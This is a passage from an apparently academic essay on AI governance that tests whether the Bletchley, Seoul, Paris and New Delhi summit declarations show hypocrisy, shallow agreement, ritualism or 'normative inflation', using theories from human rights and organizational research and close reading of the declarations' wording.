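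Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had checked for a related problem, that joining a treaty might itself increase reporting on a state's abuses. They drew 15 states at random and compared the length of the torture entries in the US State Department's annual reports three years before each state joined the Convention against Torture, in the year it joined, and three years later. They concluded that ratification had not systematically increased the reporting. But in their own figures, 11 of the 14 states that had ratified had longer entries three years afterwards than three years before, and the median length rose from 164 words to 407. Without a comparison group of states that had not ratified, nobody can tell whether joining the treaty drew this attention or the reports were getting longer for every country. Fariss's criticism applies in either case, because more detailed reports record more abuses.

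Another of their results suggests the same thing. When they allowed for differences between individual years, the harmful effect of treaties was no longer statistically significant, while the helpful effect of NGO links remained so. A worldwide rise in standards would produce that result. However, this version of the model also left out each state's past record, which could have affected the result too.

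On balance, these studies give good reason to doubt that ratifying a treaty improves conduct by itself, but only weak reason to think it makes conduct worse. Claiming that the AI declarations made competition easier goes further than alleging symbolic compliance, which means only that signing changed nothing. Human rights researchers could not establish the comparable claim about treaties even with decades of ratings for more than 150 countries, and the few AI summit texts signed since 2023 provide far less evidence.

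The comparison is also limited because human rights treaties bind their parties and UN committees review compliance, while the summit declarations are non-binding and have no such review. Breaking a declaration therefore has fewer consequences, so the declarations should be even less likely to change conduct on their own. Governments should also gain less credit from signing them.

### Why high compliance may prove little

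The countries in these studies often broke demanding promises. Governments can also avoid the burden of an agreement by promising very little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom developed this point in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), a reply to lawyers and political scientists who had observed that states mostly keep their international agreements and concluded that enforcement matters less than people think.

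Those scholars attributed good compliance partly to governments negotiating treaties to suit their interests and joining only the ones that do. Downs and his co-authors replied that, in that case, a perfect record may mean that the agreements required nothing difficult. The better measure is an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it.

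An invented example shows how compliance can differ from effect. Suppose that ten governments would each test six of their country's ten most capable AI models without an agreement. An agreement to test at least five would get 100 per cent compliance but add no tests. An agreement to test nine might lead seven governments to test nine while the other three still test six. Compliance would fall to 70 per cent, but the number of models tested would rise from 60 to 81. The first agreement would therefore have the higher compliance rate, even though only the second would increase testing.

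The same example shows why deeper agreements need enforcement. Suppose each additional test costs the government that orders it £2 million and is worth £1 million to each of the ten governments, including that one. If they all run three additional tests, each pays £6 million and gains £30 million. But a government that skips its own three tests saves £6 million and loses only £3 million in benefits, so it gains £3 million unless the others can penalize it by more than that. If the agreement required only one additional test from each government, cheating would gain a government only £1 million, and a much smaller penalty would be enough to deter it.

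A shallow agreement is not hypocritical, because its parties keep their word. It may also be useful, for example by giving officials a reason to meet and compare what they know. But it offers no evidence of restraint, so we can learn little from an AI summit signatory's good record unless we know what the signatory would have done without signing.

Depth is also hard to measure because nobody directly observes what a government would have done without the agreement, and that can change after the signing. Suppose a government promises to test six models because it already planned to, but its successor would rather test none. The promise required no change from the first government, but it is demanding for the second. It may then begin to constrain conduct, or it may prove to have been worthless all along.

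### Kept promises that miss their purpose

A government can also do exactly what it said and still not achieve what the promise was for. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) called this decoupling of means from ends in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review of the research on decoupling. Meyer and Rowan had focused on policies that organizations adopt and then ignore. Bromley and Powell added practices that organizations carry out faithfully but that have little to do with the results they are supposed to produce.

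They thought it was becoming more common. Auditors, donors and regulators now ask organizations for evidence that they follow their own policies, which makes ignoring a policy altogether riskier. Documenting a procedure is much easier than showing that it works. Organizations therefore hire staff, collect data and write reports, and this work can take substantial money and time without advancing the goal.

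This could happen with AI safety institutes after a summit. A government that promised to support such an institute might fund it well and publish its test results promptly. If developers then released every model regardless of the results, and the government did nothing, the testing would be real but would not make anyone safer. Critics who looked only for broken promises would find none. A government's defenders could list institutes, meetings and reports as proof of good faith without showing that any risk had fallen. An institute might also need years before its work affected releases, so a lack of early effects would not prove that its testing was merely symbolic.

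A gap between policy and practice need not be deliberate either. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Donal Crilly, Maurizio Zollo and Morten Hansen (2012) used 359 interviews with managers and outside stakeholders to study how 17 multinational companies handled demands for social responsibility. They reported that companies under similar pressure fell short of their policies for different reasons. Some managers evaded the policy on purpose, which was easier when outsiders could not see much of what the company did. Others faced stakeholders with conflicting demands, and without a shared view of what to do, different parts of the company responded differently.

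The same can happen in a government whose diplomats and industry officials work separately. From outside, such a government looks the same as one that deliberately talks about safety while racing to develop AI. Observers could confidently tell the two apart only with evidence from inside the government, such as an instruction to use the declaration as cover.

### Ritualism and reassurance

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the word "ritualism" its technical meaning in his essay *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938). He asked what people do when their society urges everyone to pursue a goal but gives many of them little chance of reaching it by approved means. His example was financial success in the United States. Some people break the rules to reach the goal, but Merton used the term "ritualists" for those who give up on it and keep following the rules. His typical ritualist is a cautious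 employee who no longer hopes to get ahead but still comes to work every day and fills in every form.

Ritualism in this sense differs from hypocrisy because ritualists do follow the rules. It also differs slightly from the decoupling of means from ends, because people can work hard towards a goal using methods that don't work, whereas ritualists have stopped caring about the goal. At an AI summit, the sign of ritualism would be officials who worked hard on the meeting and its text but had lost interest in whether AI became safer.

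The political scientist Murray Edelman was more concerned with the people who watch. In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), he argued that government often gives tangible benefits to well-organized interests that know what they want, such as the companies in a regulated industry. The wider public, which is unorganized and has little information, receives symbols, such as a law with a stirring preamble or a new agency to enforce it. Anxious people conclude that somebody is dealing with the problem and stop demanding action, so the industry can go on much as before.

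Of all these theories, Edelman's gives the fullest account of how talk could make contrary action easier, because he identified who feels reassured and who benefits. Applied to AI, it would mean that declarations calmed a worried public while developers and ministries got money, chips and light regulation. A weakness in his argument, which also applies to AI, is that people may stay silent after a reassuring gesture because they feel reassured, because they never cared, or because they never heard of it. Most voters could easily miss a communiqué from a two-day summit, in which case it could not have calmed them. Its more likely audience would be the researchers, campaigners, journalists and foreign officials who follow the subject.

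Hilary Charlesworth and Emma Larking brought ritual and ritualism together in their edited volume *Human Rights and the Universal Periodic Review* (2014), which is about a procedure of the UN Human Rights Council. Under this procedure, each UN member state reports on its own human rights record every few years. Other states question its delegates for a few hours and make recommendations, which the state under review may accept or only "note". All member states took part in the first round, including those with terrible records.

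The review is a ritual in the ordinary sense of a formal ceremony repeated in a fixed order. Charlesworth and Larking did not regard this as a fault. When a powerful state has to undergo the same questioning as a small one, the ceremony expresses the idea that all states answer to the same standards, and repeating it may strengthen that idea. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui cited the sociologist Émile Durkheim for the similar idea that collective rituals can influence people who do not believe in the principles behind them.

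Charlesworth and Larking worried that the ritual declines into ritualism. A government can accept dozens of recommendations and implement none, while its allies fill the session with praise or recommend that it "continue its efforts". Such a government uses the language of human rights to escape scrutiny more easily than it could by boycotting the review. On this view, good attendance at a summit and a long list of signatories could be signs that the ritual is working or that it has declined into ritualism.

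Governments do not always keep up even the ritual, though. A study that Hathaway cites found that 71 per cent of the states that had joined the older human rights treaties were late with at least one required report, and 110 states were late with five or more. One likely reason is that hardly anyone notices a missing report, whereas a government's absence from a public review or a leaders' summit is conspicuous.

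### Summits as performance

Carl Death's *Summit Theatre* (2011) analysed summits as a kind of theatre, using the UN meetings on sustainable development in Johannesburg in 2002 and on climate change in Copenhagen in 2009. Death argued that such meetings do much more than produce agreements, although people usually judge them by what the delegates agreed, and critics found both disappointing by that standard. When leaders travel long distances, make speeches and pose together, they show a worldwide audience that the right people are taking responsibility for the problem. The display can strengthen their authority even when the final text is weak. It also gives protesters a stage, so the hosts do not fully control the message.

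The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is a longer-running example. Its members hold many meetings each year, decide by consensus and avoid criticizing one another's domestic affairs. In *Making Process, Not Progress* (2007), David Martin Jones and Michael Smith argued that ASEAN had become good at keeping talks going but poor at changing how states handled serious disputes. They thought scholars who saw a new regional community in these meetings were mistaking the process for its results.

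Mathew Davies took the ceremonies more seriously in *Ritual and Region* (2018). ASEAN's members have very different political systems and often ignore their joint declarations. He argued that shared rituals and symbols help such a group present itself as united and stay together without first settling its disagreements. Jones and Smith would count a summit that changed no policy as a failure, but for Davies it might still have kept the members talking to each other, which can matter a great deal between rivals.

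"Ritual cooperation" is a convenient label for the repeated performance of meeting and declaring together, which participants value for its own sake, whatever its effect on conduct. It is not a single established theory. Merton wrote about individuals, Edelman about the American public, Charlesworth and Larking about a UN procedure, and scholars of ASEAN about one group of neighbouring countries. They disagree on whether ritual is a waste of time, a means of deception or something that makes real cooperation possible later.

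The label "ritual" is also easy to apply too freely. AI summits recur, and each has produced a text that praises cooperation, but this is not enough to show that they are rituals in the sense used here, because officials also meet repeatedly when they have a long job to do. That would take evidence that governments cared more about holding the event and issuing a text than about what the text said. Hard bargaining over the wording would be evidence against this, as would a government's refusal to sign.

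The table sets these theories beside the earlier ones and applies each of them to the summits, which most of their authors never discussed.

| Theory | What a declaration is for | Main audience | Should conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling (Meyer and Rowan) | showing that a government has the policies expected of a responsible state | outside judges, such as experts and other governments | no |
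| Counter-coupling (Brunsson) | satisfying people who demand action | those people | yes, in the opposite direction |
| Organized hypocrisy among rulers (Krasner) | affirming a norm that rulers will break when it suits them | foreign governments and supporters at home | only if power and interest favour it |
| Symbolic compliance (Hathaway; Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui) | earning credit for a stated position | foreign governments and activists | little or for the worse, unless outsiders can check or activists press |
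| Shallow agreement (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom) | recording what governments would do anyway | the other signatories | no, though compliance will be high |
| Decoupling of means from ends (Bromley and Powell) | committing governments to visible procedures | auditors, funders and regulators | procedures yes, results not necessarily |
| Symbolic politics (Edelman) | calming public anxiety | the unorganized public | no, and organized interests keep their benefits |
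| Ritualism (Merton; Charlesworth and Larking) | following the accepted procedure | fellow participants | the procedure continues and the goal fades |
| Summit as performance (Death; Davies) | displaying responsibility or unity | the watching public and the participants | not directly, though relations may improve |

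## How could one tell hypocrisy from a weak promise or a change of policy?

Many people have accused governments of talking about cooperation on AI while doing something else, but hardly any have drawn on theories of decoupling, ritual or hypocrisy. No published study seems to apply organized hypocrisy directly to the AI summits, although a study that used another name for the idea would be easy to miss. The closest work is a law article and a good deal of commentary by think tanks and journalists. These critics make several different charges, some of which could be true even if no government had been hypocritical.

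### What the critics allege

The most common complaint is that the declarations are empty. In November 2023 The Next Web reported that critics thought the Bletchley Declaration would have no real impact and that big technology companies had manipulated it. After New Delhi, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, had dismissed the text as "another round of generic voluntary promises". According to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, dozens of countries could sign it "without changing a thing". The New Delhi text indeed contains no concrete commitment to regulate AI, which makes it a shallow agreement but not necessarily a hypocritical one.

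Others think better of the texts. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, conceded that the Bletchley Declaration was thin on detail but argued that the summit had still moved the world forward on AI safety. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) credits each later summit with some progress, though too little to keep up with the technology and growing international tension. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns for AI safety, called the New Delhi commitments "not completely inconsequential". But a year earlier, according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, he had described the Paris statement's failure to address catastrophic risk as "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

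A second charge is that the summits are a show. In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Csernatoni (2024) wrote of "AI summit pageantry", in which leaders gather with great publicity and often produce only symbolic declarations and voluntary commitments. She feared that these gestures obscure the need for enforceable rules, which is close to Edelman's idea that symbols calm people who would otherwise demand action. Her evidence is that neither Bletchley nor Seoul produced binding rules to pause the development of risky AI, but this doesn't show that anyone mistook the texts for real rules or stopped asking for such rules. She also acknowledges that the Bletchley Declaration never aimed to deliver a pause, which weakens any charge of broken promises.

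Transformer called the Paris summit a "pantomime of progress" because President Macron had used it to promote French companies such as Mistral, and the organisers had moved an international scientific report on AI safety to a back room. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk who attended, gave a similar account in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025). Presentations on security threats took place in hotels around the city, while Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI and the European Commission's president announced a €200 billion fund.

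Transformer exaggerated when it said that the Paris summit ignored the earlier promises "entirely", since the summit's statement did mention them. Much of this evidence also shows leaders being frank, whereas leaders using safety talk as cover would have professed concern about the risks. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for France, dismissed existential risk as "science fiction", and US Vice President JD Vance announced that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

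The US position at New Delhi looks more like hypocrisy. On 20 February 2026 the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", and the next day the US endorsed the summit declaration. Brookings found the endorsement noteworthy from an administration that had criticized multilateral organizations and withdrawn from several. But Kak's explanation does not involve hypocrisy. She thought the wide support, especially from a government that had held out in Paris, showed that the AI industry approved of the agenda. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a think tank on European policy, also thought the breadth was deliberate. She pointed out that the declaration created no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability, and reported that it never uses the words "risk" or "safety". If they are right, the endorsement barely contradicted Kratsios's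 statement.

Only some critics directly compare words with deeds. In *The Tragedy of AI Governance* (Just Security, 2023), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman wrote that "words and actions are running in opposite directions", though he was discussing AI governance in general and did not mention the summits. He pointed to companies that were releasing more powerful products ever faster and shrinking their safety teams, despite years of published principles. He blamed the shift of power from governments to companies, governments' fear of driving innovation abroad, and the weakness of international institutions, all of which could explain the gap even if governments were not using their words as cover.

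Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, found another mismatch between talk and conduct, this one at the event itself. The Indian hosts spoke of democratizing AI, but civil society groups had no place in the main discussions on the day the heads of the big technology companies attended. This offers little evidence about the race to build frontier AI.

The law article, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), argues that officials and companies in the US and China invoke national security to persuade people that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. According to Abiri, this thinking limits regulation at home and reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle". Weak declarations are then a result of the race, which reverses the theory of cover's claim that declarations make the race easier. The Mint column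 adds that each superpower can use the other's speed as an excuse for not slowing down. If so, they have less need of a declaration for that purpose. One could test the theory of cover by looking at how officials defend AI subsidies or lighter rules when challenged. If declarations provide cover, officials should sometimes cite the ones they signed, and not only the threat from a rival.

### Decoupling inside AI companies

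Researchers have applied decoupling theory to AI companies, if not to governments. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former staff whose job was to bring principles such as fairness and transparency into a company's products. They wanted to know what happens to those principles after a company publishes them.

The ethics staff rarely met open hostility. Colleagues said they were happy to help, but the staff usually had no authority to delay a product and had to win people over one at a time. Managers cared most about launch dates, so a team near its deadline would say it had no time for changes. Companies rewarded teams for meeting numerical targets, such as revenue or monthly users, and harms that had not happened were hard to quantify. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the working relationships that ethics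 staff depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their company.

Critics often call this "ethics washing", meaning that a company advertises principles to protect its reputation. Ali and colleagues considered that explanation too simple, because ethics staff did sometimes get products changed, and a few companies had begun to require a formal assessment early in a product's development. Their evidence is limited because many of the more than 150 people they approached declined, owing to confidentiality agreements or legal advice, and most of those who agreed to talk were on the ethics side of these disputes. They also didn't measure whether publishing principles made outsiders criticize the companies less, so the study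 is evidence of decoupling but not of counter-coupling.

Nobody seems to have interviewed government officials on both sides of AI policy in this way. Drawing on the company study, researchers could ask them whether a declaration's negotiators had any say over chip exports or subsidies, whether the officials in charge of subsidies had read it, and whether anyone's career depended on carrying it out.

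### Five predictions

Five inferences from the theories are specific enough to test against the declarations.

If governments use declarations to satisfy people who want incompatible things, the texts should endorse the conflicting norms of caution and rapid progress without saying which comes first when they clash. The Seoul leaders' "inter-related goals" of safety, innovation and inclusivity fit, although an honest compromise might read the same way. A text that ranked its goals, or had only one, would count against the prediction. The New Delhi declaration fits less well than Seoul's if, as Bologa argues, its core promise is growth and diffusion with no call for restraint.

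Brunsson's account also implies that different parts of a government do the talking and the acting, but at the top the same person sometimes did both. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, spoke of global solutions at Bletchley, and her department also administers US export controls on advanced chips. Macron hosted the Paris summit and announced the investment himself. Krasner's model of a calculating ruler fits such cases better, though officials lower down may still have worked without knowing what others were doing.

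Third, talk should grow as contrary action grows. Whether it has depends on what counts as talk. The number of endorsers roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, but the wording about danger became weaker. Counter-coupling requires talk of restraint, because only that would satisfy people who want restraint. Talk has instead moved away from restraint, as the race has, which counts against the prediction. Even if safety talk and AI spending had risen together, rapid advances in the technology could have caused both.

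The central prediction is that signing reduces criticism of competing. One could test this by comparing how often and how harshly people criticized governments' subsidies, chip controls or lighter rules before and after a declaration, both for governments that signed and for those that did not. Criticism might instead rise, because a declaration gives opponents something to quote. Complaints from think tanks and campaigners suggest that signing did not satisfy the people who follow the subject most closely. But many of these complaints were about the texts and the events, so a declaration could still have drawn criticism away from the competition itself.

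Finally, if signing protects a government from criticism, one that refuses to sign should be criticized more for the same policies. The US and UK did not sign in Paris, so this can be tested, provided that one separates anger at their competitive policies from annoyance at their snubbing the host. The US is an especially useful case because the same administration refused to sign in Paris and endorsed the New Delhi text a year later.

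### Five rival explanations

The simplest alternative to hypocrisy is that the declarations never ruled out competition. A government that promised to study risks and then subsidized data centres has not contradicted itself. But it might still be hypocritical even if it broke no clause. Brunsson's politicians could satisfy voters with a ranking on a list, which committed them to nothing. The evidence therefore includes what people at the time thought a government had promised, as well as the literal text.

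A new government may also have changed course. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that the Paris summit was partly about "adapting to post-election political realities", and Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks before it. A president who openly rejects a predecessor's policy is not being hypocritical. But the change of president cannot explain competition that began earlier. Chesterman was already describing in 2023 how the US, under the administration that signed the Bletchley declaration, was trying to limit China's access to high-performance chips. The change also doesn't explain why the Trump administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration after refusing the Paris one.

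Governments may sincerely see safety and leadership as compatible. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) reports that Raimondo said at Bletchley that "even as nations compete vigorously", they must look for global solutions to global problems. She said this on the same stage as China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, so she was open about the competition. Sincerity would rule out Krasner's kind of hypocrisy but not Brunsson's. The better test is what a government does when the aims conflict, for example when safety testing would delay a domestic company's new model, because officials' belief in safety makes little difference if they never put it first.

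Lack of capacity is a more sympathetic explanation. Chesterman noted that companies released all but three of the dozens of significant machine learning models in one 2022 count. In 2021 the US government gave $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone. A government with few experts and little control over the technology might sincerely promise safety and fail to deliver it. However, lack of capacity explains only why governments did not restrain companies. Governments chose to pay for data centres and block chip exports, and they had the means to do both. One could learn more from what they did after gaining new staff or legal powers.

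The last possibility is that the declarations had no effect at all. A government's conduct would look the same under this possibility as under ordinary decoupling, so the evidence has to come from the audience. If hardly anyone knew about a declaration, or if those who did went on pressing governments as before, it did not shield governments from pressure.

| Rival explanation | What to observe | Result that favours the rival | Result that favours hypocrisy |
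|---|---|---|---|
| The text never excluded competing | what the text said and how people understood it when governments signed | nobody took it as a promise of restraint | its audience took it as such a promise, and signatories encouraged this |
| A new government changed course | when the competitive policy began | after the change of government | under the leaders who signed |
| Governments see safety and leadership as compatible | decisions in which the two conflicted | the government sometimes gave up an advantage for safety | it never did |
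| Governments lacked capacity | what they did once they had the staff and powers to act | they used them to reduce risk | they left them unused |
| The declarations had no effect | criticism of competitive policies after signing | it continued as before | it fell, compared with criticism of similar governments that had not signed |

Different rows may apply to different governments, or to one government at different times. The US signed at Bletchley under one president and in New Delhi under another, so its record could be explained partly by a change of government and partly by a weak text.

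No single result in the last column would be enough either. Criticism could fall after signing because a sincere government had reassured people. Leaders who signed while competing might have promised nothing that their policies contradicted. To show that signing gave a government cover, one would need evidence both that an audience expected restraint from it and that criticism of it fell.

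## Did the declarations promise anything that an AI race would break?

Whether people could reasonably expect restraint from the signatories depends partly on the wording of the declarations. One way to test that wording is to consider a government that races to build stronger models, using subsidies, data centres, chip controls and lighter rules, and ask which undertakings it would have broken. Such a government might also walk out of international talks or hide what its laboratories find, but it could race without doing either.

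### Bletchley

In the official text that the UK government published, the Bletchley governments resolved four times to do something: to work together towards safe AI, to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, to support an international network of safety research, and to keep up a global dialogue. A government can do all of this while racing to develop AI. The closest the declaration came to promising action was a resolution to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, which left each government to judge when action was appropriate. The short text uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times.

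The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration noticed the AI race. The declaration mentions the "rapid and uncertain rate of change" in AI and the "acceleration of investment in technology". The signatories concluded that understanding the risks was especially urgent, but they did not promise to slow the investment. They also assumed further progress, since they planned to sustain their understanding "as capabilities continue to increase".

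Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same assumption in UN and OECD texts. He calls it determinism, meaning that governments treat the advance of AI as inevitable. Governments that believe this have little reason to draft a clause about stopping. Natorski illustrates his claim with selected quotations. He cites the Bletchley Declaration only for the related habit of pairing opportunities with risks, but the phrase about capabilities fits determinism too.

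Of the Bletchley undertakings, a race could most plausibly break the plan to build "respective risk-based policies" to ensure safety. The governments added that their approaches may differ "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. These exceptions let a government choose voluntary standards or public testing over legislation, but they do not obviously let it have no policy at all. A government that scrapped its only safeguards against frontier risks to help its companies go faster would have to explain how this fit the undertaking, though it could reply that whatever policy remained suited its circumstances. Such exceptions are common in AI diplomacy. Natorski quotes Annika Knauer, who warned in a legal commentary on a 2024 UN resolution that states could opt out "under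 the pretext of their own national strategies and requirements".

The governments also left the word "safe" undefined. Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, argues that a hiring system could reject people for reasons tied to race or gender and still pass as safe as long as nobody could see what it was doing, because the governments and companies promoting AI safety did not insist on transparency. He overstates this, since the Bletchley governments listed transparency among the issues to address and encouraged developers to provide it. But they set no standard for judging a system unsafe, so it is hard to accuse a government of promoting unsafe AI.

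The declaration contains nothing about chips, data centres or military use.

### Seoul

Governments came closer to accepting duties in Seoul, although the leaders' declaration is mild. In the Australian Government's copy, the leaders "support", "strive", "advocate" and "aim". The only thing they say they "will" do is include a wide range of people in conversations about AI governance. In the annex on safety science, they express a "shared intent to take steps" towards a common understanding, and these steps "may include" sharing information about models and their risks. A race gives governments reasons to keep such information secret, but a government that shared none of it would not break a promise to share, because the annex says only that it may.

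The ministers went further, recognizing "our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own jurisdictions, and an increasing role in promoting outside evaluations of models that could pose severe risks. They also acknowledged the need to prevent highly autonomous models from being misused or misaligned (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). These are the clearest duties that governments accepted in any of the summit declarations. Recognizing a role is weaker than promising to perform it by a certain date, but a government would contradict what its minister had endorsed if it later said that managing frontier risk was not its role, or opposed all outside testing to speed up releases.

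The first of these duties covers only "commercially or publicly available" models. It seems to leave out military systems, as well as models that a company or state builds and keeps to itself, which a race could well produce.

The ministers used their strongest verb, "committed", four times, but never in the section on safety. They described themselves as committed to an environment that favours AI innovation, to making AI resources more available to researchers, to AI education, and to "supporting and promoting advancements in AI technologies". They also assumed that governments should prioritize investment and research, and they mentioned chips and data centres only to encourage companies to make them less wasteful. A government that paid for more computing power for its universities and start-ups would be keeping these commitments.

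In one clause with a deadline, the ministers wrote that they "plan" to identify thresholds of severe risk, with the "ambition" of developing proposals before the Paris summit. The trade magazine Computer Weekly, in *AI Seoul Summit*, reported that the countries had "committed" to shared thresholds, under a headline about "red lines". A government would miss the deadline if it neglected the work, whether or not it was racing to develop AI, and meeting the deadline would have produced only a proposal for others to consider.

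Companies made the firmest promise in Seoul. According to Freshfields, each agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below thresholds it would set itself. A company that released a model above its own threshold because a rival was about to launch would break this promise. Governments made no matching promise, such as to block a launch when a model exceeded its company's threshold. Natorski finds that governments regularly keep their commitments separate from those of companies and retain control over how they carry out their own.

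### Paris and New Delhi

Safety had become a smaller part of the agenda before the Paris summit met. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the summit's five topics as public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. In the statement's opening paragraph, which the Prime Minister of Canada also published, the signatories invoked the principle that "countries must have ownership of their transition strategies", which gives countries much the same latitude as Bletchley's reference to national circumstances. They also wrote that they "have identified priorities and launched concrete actions", which describes past actions and so commits them to nothing they could later break.

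A race could work against some of the Paris priorities. Data centres use a lot of electricity, which makes environmentally sustainable AI harder to achieve, and a government that backs one national champion may increase the market concentration that the signatories wanted to avoid. But the signatories set no limit on emissions or market share, so no one could say when a government had broken its word.

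The New Delhi text is even weaker. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and its endorsers "take note" of something six times. Their most direct promise was to "work to foster shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty", of how AI could serve humanity. On security, they recognized the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policies that enable innovation. The draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February is nearly identical, so diplomats did not weaken the text at the last minute.

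Building stronger models would not break anything in the declaration. Export controls are harder to reconcile with it, because the endorsers recognized the importance of affordable access to AI resources for "all countries", and governments use chip controls to deny some countries that access. But export controls need not break the declaration either, since the endorsers only took note of a charter on access and described its purpose as promoting access "while respecting national laws", which include export controls.

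| Undertaking | Key wording | Would racing alone break it? | What would break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: cooperate on frontier risks | "resolve" | no | leaving the talks |
| Bletchley: build risk-based policies | "our approaches may differ" | no, unless the government dropped its safeguards to go faster | having no such policy |
| Seoul leaders: share safety science | "shared intent", "may include" | no | almost nothing |
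| Seoul ministers: manage frontier risks at home | "recognize our role" | no, unless the government gave up that role to go faster | refusing any such role |
| Seoul ministers: propose risk thresholds | "plan", "ambition" | no | neglecting the work |
| Paris: sustainable AI and open markets | "priorities" | it could work against them | no clear point of breach |
| New Delhi: foster shared understanding | "will work to" | no | refusing to discuss the subject |
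| Companies at Seoul: hold back models that are too risky | "not to develop or deploy", in Freshfields' summary | yes, if a company ignored its thresholds to keep up | the same (governments did not promise this) |

### A weak promise, described as a strong one

These texts do not forbid governments to race. On the wording alone, the agreement is shallow, and a critic who says that racing breaks a promise is mistaken. A critic could fairly accuse a government of breaking a promise only on narrower grounds, for example if it abandoned all policy on frontier risk after Bletchley or disowned the role its minister accepted in Seoul, and only if it had endorsed the text in question. China, one of the two leading competitors, endorsed neither Seoul declaration, so critics cannot hold it to the most specific duties.

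As host, the UK government described the promises more generously. Its chair's summary called the Bletchley Declaration a "landmark agreement" that recognized the need for "collaborative action on frontier AI safety". ADS's *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration* (2023), an announcement from a British aerospace and defence trade body, says the countries agreed on the urgent need to "collectively manage potential risks". Someone who read only these accounts could have expected governments to manage frontier risk together, but the countries had resolved to act only as each thought appropriate. That difference could be hypocrisy in Brunsson's sense, but the UK's summary does not show that the US or Chinese government encouraged the same expectation.

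### Floridi on normative inflation

A declaration that promises too little to be broken may still do harm. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026), the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that the international governance of AI suffers from too many declarations as well as too few laws. He compares this to monetary inflation, in which each banknote buys less because a central bank issues money faster than the economy produces goods. When governments and institutions issue declarations faster than they build the means to enforce them, each declaration does less to change what people expect and do. The first may have a real effect and the second may reinforce it, but by the tenth or twentieth, a new declaration mainly shows that nobody has moved beyond declaring. Floridi admits that the comparison is imperfect, because a declaration backed by credible enforcement keeps its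 value.

Floridi calls the result a "crying wolf" effect. Unlike the shepherd boy's warnings in Aesop's fable, these warnings are true, but nobody acts on them, so listeners reasonably learn to ignore the next one. He cites Breznitz's 1984 research on false alarms, which found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings when nothing follows. The companies and governments that ought to change their conduct have no reason to. They join in because "participation is free and refusal is reputationally risky", and then change as little as possible.

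Institutions can keep producing new texts without anyone planning it, because each wants to look relevant. Floridi thinks that powerful states and companies also keep the system weak on purpose, because they benefit from having no binding rules. He concedes that an outsider cannot tell from the declaration whether a failure to agree was honest or deliberate.

The harm, he argues, comes from a "governance illusion" that affects groups differently. Members of the public and political leaders who do not follow the subject see a lot of activity and assume that someone is in charge. Campaigners and experts are not misled, but they spend their time on advisory panels and drafts, and when they demand binding rules, officials can answer that governance is already under way. This is close to counter-coupling, but it explains in more detail how the pressure for action weakens.

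Floridi supports the argument mainly by analogy and does not measure whether people pressed governments less after any AI summit. He cites Hathaway's finding on human rights treaties, though he calls it contested. He also cites the history of self-regulation by internet companies between 2004 and 2019, when hundreds of codes and principles changed little until the EU passed binding laws. He knows this history firsthand, as an adviser to or member of all the initiatives he names. But he notes that governments have different incentives from companies.

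He does not reject all soft law. He distinguishes iterative soft law, which moves step by step towards binding rules, from substitutive soft law, which takes their place. He counts decades of non-binding data protection frameworks as iterative because they shaped the EU's binding General Data Protection Regulation. One objection to his pessimism is that AI governance is young. Nuclear governance also began in fragments, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, more than two decades after the first nuclear explosions in 1945. He replies that AI changes much faster than nuclear technology did, which leaves institutions less time to catch up, and that the actors best placed to build stronger institutions have the least incentive to do so.

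### Do the summits fail his test?

Floridi offers four indicators for telling the two kinds of soft law apart while diplomats are still drafting. He asks whether a text has

- an expiry date or a review mechanism;
- an explicit statement that it prepares the way for a binding instrument, with a timeline;
- specific responsibilities for identifiable actors;
- monitoring or reporting obligations, however minimal.

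He considers a text with none of the four indicators "almost certainly substitutive", but a text with all four may still achieve nothing if governments lose interest. He classes the texts from all four summits as substitutive. The New Delhi declaration is the only one he says fails on every indicator, and its wording supports him. His reasons for the other three are brief and do not follow the list of indicators closely.

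He writes that the Bletchley Declaration had no follow-up timeline, which isn't quite right. In it, the governments looked forward to "meeting again in 2024", and they did. But this was weak follow-up, because nobody had to report at the meeting on what they had done since the last one. It would satisfy the first indicator only on a generous reading, and it is irrelevant to the second.

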